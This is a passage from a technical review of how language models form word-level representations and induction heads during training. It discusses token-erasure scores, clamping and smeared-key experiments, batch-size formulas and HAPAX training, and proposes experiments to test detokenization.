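Another sign of detokenization is that a word's individual tokens become harder to recover from the model's internal vectors. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear classifiers on Llama 2-7B and Llama 3-8B to recover nearby tokens from the vector at each position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the classifiers' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply in the early layers, but it did not at other tokens.

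They turned the effect into a score for any sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to $q$. Let $\delta(t,i)$ be the drop, between layers 1 and 9, in the probability that the classifier at position $t$ gives to the true token $i$ places away. The score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{1+2n}\Big(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\;\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\Big),$$

where $s$ is +1 if the token at $t+i$ belongs to the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. For "R" and "alph", suppose that the vector at "alph" loses 0.6 for "alph" itself and 0.7 for "R", and that the three drops for tokens before the word are 0.1 each. The score is then $(0.6 + 0.7 - 0.3)/5 = 0.2$. Forgetting the pieces of the word raises the score, and forgetting its neighbours lowers it.

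The score is a crude detector of multi-token words. On Wikipedia text, it picked out about 1,800 sequences in Llama 2-7B, of which 45% were multi-token words or names. It found under 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama 3-8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, although many of the others were set phrases or pieces of code. Feucht and colleagues describe erasure as a footprint of the process that forms word representations, but this explanation is a hypothesis.

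### Measuring detokenization during training

A literature search found no study that applies token erasure, canonicity or any similar measure of detokenization to a series of checkpoints. There is therefore no direct test of whether detokenization comes before or after induction heads.

Repeating an existing test at each checkpoint would be feasible. The erasure score needs six classifiers per checkpoint, and for the Llama models each one took six to eight hours on a single graphics card. But several of the existing tests could give misleading results on a model that has barely started training.

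If attention hasn't yet brought "R" to the position of "alph", the classifier can't find it at layer 1, so there is no drop in accuracy to measure as erasure. The erasure score could then rise when previous-token information first arrives, rather than when erasure develops. Reporting the accuracy at both layers, instead of only the difference, would help to separate the two.

Busigin and Pinter have a test that takes less compute. They average the early-layer vectors for the fifth of split words that their finished model reconstructs best, subtract the average for the worst fifth, and measure how far a new word's vector points in the resulting direction. In Llama 2-7B, this separated good splits from bad ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. But even an untrained model has a best fifth and a worst fifth, so a high score at an early checkpoint wouldn't show that the model was joining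 word pieces.

Tests that rely on the model's output, such as asking it to repeat a word, can give dates that are too late. He and colleagues took the vector that Pythia 1B produces after "The keys to the cabinet" at step 1,000. The unembedding matrix from that step turned the vector into a preference for "is", but the final model's matrix turned it into a preference for "are". The vector therefore already held information that the model could not yet use in its output. The same problem affects the copying scores for concept induction heads, because those scores measure changes in output probability, but it does not affect measures of where the heads attend.

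Researchers could easily change Ge and colleagues' crosscoder rule to *keep* features for specific pairs of tokens, but the resulting dates might be too early. The crosscoder's encoder adds up its inputs and applies a threshold, just like the neuron that detects "R" and "alph" together, so it could produce a "Ralph" feature from a model that still stores the two pieces separately. The penalty on active features would favour this for common words, because one feature incurs a smaller penalty than two. To rule out this error, researchers could apply the Google DeepMind team's test for combined inputs to the model's own vectors at each checkpoint.

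## Experiments that change an early step and measure the later ones

Two parts of a model can appear in a fixed order without the later one depending on the earlier. A stronger test of dependence is to change the earlier part and train the model again. Such experiments can test whether induction heads and multi-token features form sooner if the model has previous-token information from the first step of training, and whether they form later if that information arrives late. They can also test which parts still develop if copying from context never helps the model.

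Four studies have run roughly this kind of experiment. They give good evidence about induction heads but only indirect evidence about detokenization, because none of them measured when it forms.

### Mixing the preceding token into the keys

One way to supply previous-token information is to build it into attention. For *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson and colleagues trained models with "smeared" keys, in which each head blends the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

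$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}.$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a weight between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its ordinary key.

Suppose "grey heron" appears earlier in a text, the current token is a second "grey", and $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.2. The key at "heron" is then 80% the key of "grey", while the key at the first "grey" contains only 20% of it. A query that matches "grey" scores four times as high at "heron", which is the token to copy. A single head can therefore do what an induction circuit does.

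With this change, one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lack, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The main text reports the same result for larger models, but the model descriptions list smeared versions with only one and two layers. Each model was also trained only once. Still, the result is good evidence that the need to obtain previous-token information helps determine when induction heads form in small models.

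If supplying the previous-token step makes the circuit form sooner, that doesn't show that previous-token heads normally form first, because supplying the last part would also speed up the circuit's formation. In the synthetic task that Bietti and colleagues studied, the previous-token matrix seemed to be the last part of the circuit that the model learned.

Smeared keys also provide less than a previous-token head does, because they affect where a head attends but don't put "the previous token was *R*" into the residual stream at "alph". They therefore wouldn't directly help a neuron that detects "Ralph". Even if the researchers had looked for detokenization in these models and found that it emerged at the usual time, that would have been weak evidence about whether it depends on previous-token heads.

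### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, intervened on smaller pieces of the circuit. They used sequences of images and labels rather than natural text. Each sequence has an image of a handwritten character, its label, a second image, its label, and then one of the two images again. The labels change at random between sequences, so the model has to find the earlier copy of the image and repeat the label that followed it. There were 50 characters and 5 labels, and the model had two attention layers and no MLPs.

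The model soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave it 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose to nearly 100% as induction heads formed. This plateau resembles the delay that the unigram solution seemed to cause in the Markov-chain task.

To find out what caused the delay, Singh and colleagues left only one head active in the second layer and fixed parts of the computation at their ideal values throughout training, a method they call clamping. The rest of the model trained as usual.

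| Part supplied from the start | What the model still had to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Everything else | Similar phase change |
| The first layer's attention and copying | Matching and copying in the second layer | Phase change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
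| Copying of the label | The first layer's part and matching | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| All of the matching, including the first layer's part | Copying of the label | Smooth improvement |
| The first layer's part and copying of the label | Matching in the second layer | Nearly smooth improvement |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact to produce the phase change: the previous-token step, the matching, and the copying of the label. They illustrate this with a small model whose output is a product. In its simplest form, with three numbers that should multiply to 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$ and the push on $a$ is

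$$(1-abc)\,bc.$$

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this push is about 0.01. Fixing $c$ at 1 raises it to about 0.1, and fixing both $b$ and $c$ at 1 raises it to 0.9. Each part learns slowly while the others are weak, so supplying any one of them speeds up the rest. A faster phase change therefore doesn't show which part would have come first without the intervention.

The second row of the table matters most for determining when previous-token heads emerge. Previous-token scores measure exactly the attention pattern that these researchers supplied, and supplying it barely changed when the model learned the task. A model can apparently have a near-perfect previous-token pattern and be hardly any closer to having an induction circuit. This is consistent with the heads at Pythia step 512, which had the pattern but no measurable function.

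More previous-token attention can make learning much slower, as it did when Singh and colleagues forced every first-layer head to attend to the previous token. They suspect that some of those heads would otherwise have helped with copying, but they didn't test this.

Where the information sits in the residual stream also matters. In another experiment, the researchers gave a new model the trained first layer of an earlier run. The second layer learned much faster when the earlier run had the same starting weights as the new model than when it had different ones. So a working previous-token head isn't enough for fast learning if the later layer's starting weights are poorly suited to reading its output.

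The drop from 200,000 iterations to 75,000 probably overstates how much an early previous-token head would help. The clamp kept the preceding token separate from the current one, whereas a real head adds its output to a residual stream that already holds the current token. The clamp also supplied a clean query. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this made the task easier.

The researchers also changed the data. Adding characters delayed matching but not copying, while adding labels delayed only copying. Either change postponed the whole circuit. The researchers suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. This is plausible, but choosing between 5 labels is very different from choosing between 50,000 tokens.

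Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave each one a perfect induction pattern, and measured the remaining loss. Copying seemed to emerge suddenly across these checkpoints, but it improved smoothly when the model trained with that pattern in place from the start. In any study that uses saved checkpoints, a component's sudden rise may therefore reflect the other parts it has to train alongside.

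### Changing the batch size and context length

Aoyama and colleagues changed training conditions that affect a language model more broadly. Their formula for when induction heads start to form can be worked through for one of their own small models, with a batch of 16 sequences and a context of 1,024 tokens:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{16^{0.37} \times 1024^{0.62}} \approx \frac{574{,}000}{2.79 \times 73.5} \approx 2{,}800 \text{ steps}.$$

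Each step covers 16,384 tokens, so this is about 46 million tokens of training. Doubling the context to 2,048 makes the start earlier in steps, at about 1,800, but later in tokens, at 60 million. By the same formula, Pythia needs roughly 18 times as many tokens as the small model but only a seventh of the steps.

(The paper gives the constant $e^{13.26}$ as 750,000, which is 31% too high. With that value, the estimate for Pythia moves from step 390 to about step 511. The unrounded coefficients give 409.)

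The formula comes from 35 models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no detectable difference. When fitted to four-fifths of the models, it explained 77% to 93% of the variance in the rest. The main weakness is that the researchers mostly varied batch size at a single context length and context length at a single batch size. The six Pythia models all have the same batch size and context length, so they add little evidence about how the two factors work together.

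Aoyama and colleagues found that batch size and context length affect when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. But these settings affect everything a model learns, so changing them doesn't isolate an early step. They also scored only induction heads, not previous-token heads or n-gram learning, so the early steps might all move together when the batch size changes, or the gaps between them might grow or shrink.

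### Changing how often pairs repeat

Copying is useful because pairs of tokens repeat, so changing how often they repeat is a more specific intervention. Aoyama and colleagues cut natural text into chunks of 64 tokens and varied the share of chunks with no repeated pair. Models that saw more repetition ended up with higher prefix-matching scores, but the scores started to rise at the same point in training.

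When copying was more useful for prediction, these models developed stronger induction heads, but not earlier. In the experiments on context length, models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never developed induction heads, and over 95% of chunks that short contain no repeated pair.

For finer control, they defined two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. Take this ten-token text:

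"grey heron landed ; grey heron flew ; grey gull"

Four of the tokens are repeats: the second "grey", the second "heron", the second semicolon and the third "grey". The frequency is therefore 0.4. The second "grey" is again followed by "heron", and the second semicolon is again followed by "grey". The other two repeats are followed by different tokens than before, so the reliability is 0.5.

Aoyama and colleagues counted token pairs in web text, generated sequences from those counts while imposing a chosen frequency and reliability, and trained 50 models on different combinations. At a reliability of 10%, no model formed induction heads, however often tokens repeated. At a frequency of 10%, models formed them whenever reliability was above 10%. A frequency of 80% with a reliability of 10% produces the same share of tokens that complete a repeated pair (8%) as a frequency of 10% with a reliability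 of 80%, but only the second combination gives rise to induction heads. Reliability therefore seems to matter more than frequency.

These sequences also lack longer n-grams such as "keep in mind", though the researchers don't discuss this. Each token comes from a table of pairs, so the token before the current one barely helps predict the next one, except through repetition. Induction heads formed anyway, as they did in the Markov-chain task, so a model doesn't have to learn longer n-grams first. Learning them could still affect when induction heads form in ordinary text. These runs can't show whether it does, because the researchers only tested whether the heads were present at the end.

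A last set of artificial data lacked even the corpus bigrams, so each token was as likely after one token as after any other, apart from the imposed repetition. No model trained on this data developed a high prefix-matching score, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. This might suggest that learning bigrams helps induction heads form, but it isn't obvious how, since other measures of induction did rise in some of these models and a model can learn corpus bigrams without attention.

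### Training a model that gains nothing by copying

Training on natural text always rewards some copying. *In-Context Learning Without Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) removed that reward with a method called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. The model still reads every token, but HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if that token and the one before it have already occurred together in the same context. In "grey heron landed ; grey heron flew", the second "heron" is left out, but "flew" and the second "grey" still count.

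This makes copying useless and also puts the model under some pressure not to copy, because the induction rule is wrong on every token that counts toward the loss.

They trained models with 1 billion parameters on the Pile for 20,000 steps, or about 40 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings. A stricter version also skips pairs that merely resemble an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without its leading space.

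| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX | Stricter HAPAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens left out of the loss | 0% | 31.7% | 52.5% |
| Relative drop in accuracy at repeating random tokens | – | 66% | 89% |
| Average prefix-matching score of the top ten heads | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Accuracy at giving a country's capital | 29.6% | 42.3% | 29.6% |
| Accuracy at turning present tense into past | 54.6% | 78.8% | 41.6% |
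| Accuracy at labelling sentiment | 64.1% | 15.8% | 0.0% |

The ordinary model showed the usual sudden gain in predicting the 500th token relative to the 50th, but the HAPAX model didn't, and by the end of training it predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. On tokens that induction couldn't predict, however, the HAPAX model gradually gained slightly more from context than the ordinary one. The sudden gain therefore seems to come mainly from copying.

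The tasks in the last three rows of the table require the model to infer a rule from five examples and produce its own answer. Of the 21 such tasks with a clear difference, which include translation, the HAPAX model did better on 13. On a second test, which removed every example that contained the right answer, it did better on 24 of 25. The second test probably overstates its ability, because a model that has learned to avoid repeating itself has an advantage when the right answer never appears among the examples, especially if there are only a few possible labels.

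Even without that test, the result is good evidence that this kind of in-context learning doesn't need strong copying. It is weaker evidence that this learning needs no induction heads, because the HAPAX model still had some. One head had a prefix-matching score near 1. Of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six attended like induction heads but made the right token *less* likely on repeated random text.

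Şahin and colleagues also tried to suppress induction heads directly, but failed. When they penalised the prefix-matching pattern, the model learned to copy from a neighbouring position instead. When they reset the weights of any head whose score passed 0.3, a smaller model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual. Blocking an attention pattern doesn't guarantee that the model loses the ability it supports, and an experiment that tried to block previous-token heads could have the same problem.

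### Previous-token heads and words in the HAPAX models

HAPAX removes the benefit of copying, but other uses of the preceding token remain. Şahin and colleagues suggest that previous-token heads may still form because they help with detokenization, which would explain why some induction patterns persist. This is a conjecture, because the researchers didn't track previous-token heads during HAPAX training.

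In the ordinary model at step 5,000, the first strong previous-token head was in layer 4. Inserting that layer's output into the same model at step 0, before any training, raised the highest prefix-matching score among the later heads from 0.076 to 0.122. The three heads that responded most were also among the top induction heads in the fully trained model.

So some random heads behave slightly like induction heads as soon as previous-token information is available. The effect is small compared with the trained model's top heads, which average 0.61. It also comes from running the model once, not from training it with that information in place. A longer experiment could show whether those heads would have developed sooner.

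The closest thing to a word-level measurement is the concept copying score, which Feucht and colleagues designed to find heads that copy whole words. The scores were similar in the HAPAX and ordinary models. If those heads do copy whole words, weaker copying of tokens did little damage to the representations they read. But the comparison does not show when any word representation formed.

HAPAX also changes the training signal for split words. Once "Ralph", split into "R" and "alph", has appeared in a text, the loss excludes every later "alph" that follows "R", so the model gets less practice at finishing words it has already seen. But representing "Ralph" as a whole probably helps mostly with predicting what comes after the name, and many of those tokens still count toward the loss. Detokenization could therefore develop nearly as usual, but nobody has tested this.

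### Experiments that would test detokenization

None of these four studies altered previous-token information and then looked for a feature specific to a word. The most direct experiment would add a transformed copy of the preceding token's embedding to the residual stream at every position, from the first step of training. Researchers could then compare the model's representations of split words that share their last fragment, such as "po/or" and "err/or", at each checkpoint. If the correct whole-word representations appeared earlier than in an ordinary model, a lack of previous-token information would normally be what delays detokenization. If they appeared at the same time, the more likely cause of the delay would be the MLPs that combine the fragments.

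The RWKV models that Michaelov and colleagues trained alongside transformers come close to this design, because they get the preceding token without an attention head. Comparing when RWKV models and transformers develop multi-token features would take little work, but the two differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

Withholding the information would be harder, because it could still reach "alph" through a later layer or another position even if researchers stopped early layers from attending to the preceding token. They would have to confirm that the information was missing, not just that the previous-token scores were low.

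The dependence might also go in the other direction, if split words create much of the need for previous-token heads. A vocabulary that splits fewer words would reduce that need, and researchers could test whether the heads then form later or not at all. But such a vocabulary would have to be larger, which could slow copying for the reason Singh and colleagues give. Names and fixed phrases would also still span several tokens.

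The HAPAX runs may be the easiest place to start because Şahin and colleagues saved checkpoints every 100 steps, whereas Pythia's public checkpoints are much further apart after step 512. A crosscoder fitted to the HAPAX checkpoints could show whether new features and the change in their directions still appear near step 1,000 when the model has little reason to copy. If features for particular split words appeared on the same schedule in both models, that would be the first direct evidence that detokenization can emerge without strong induction heads.
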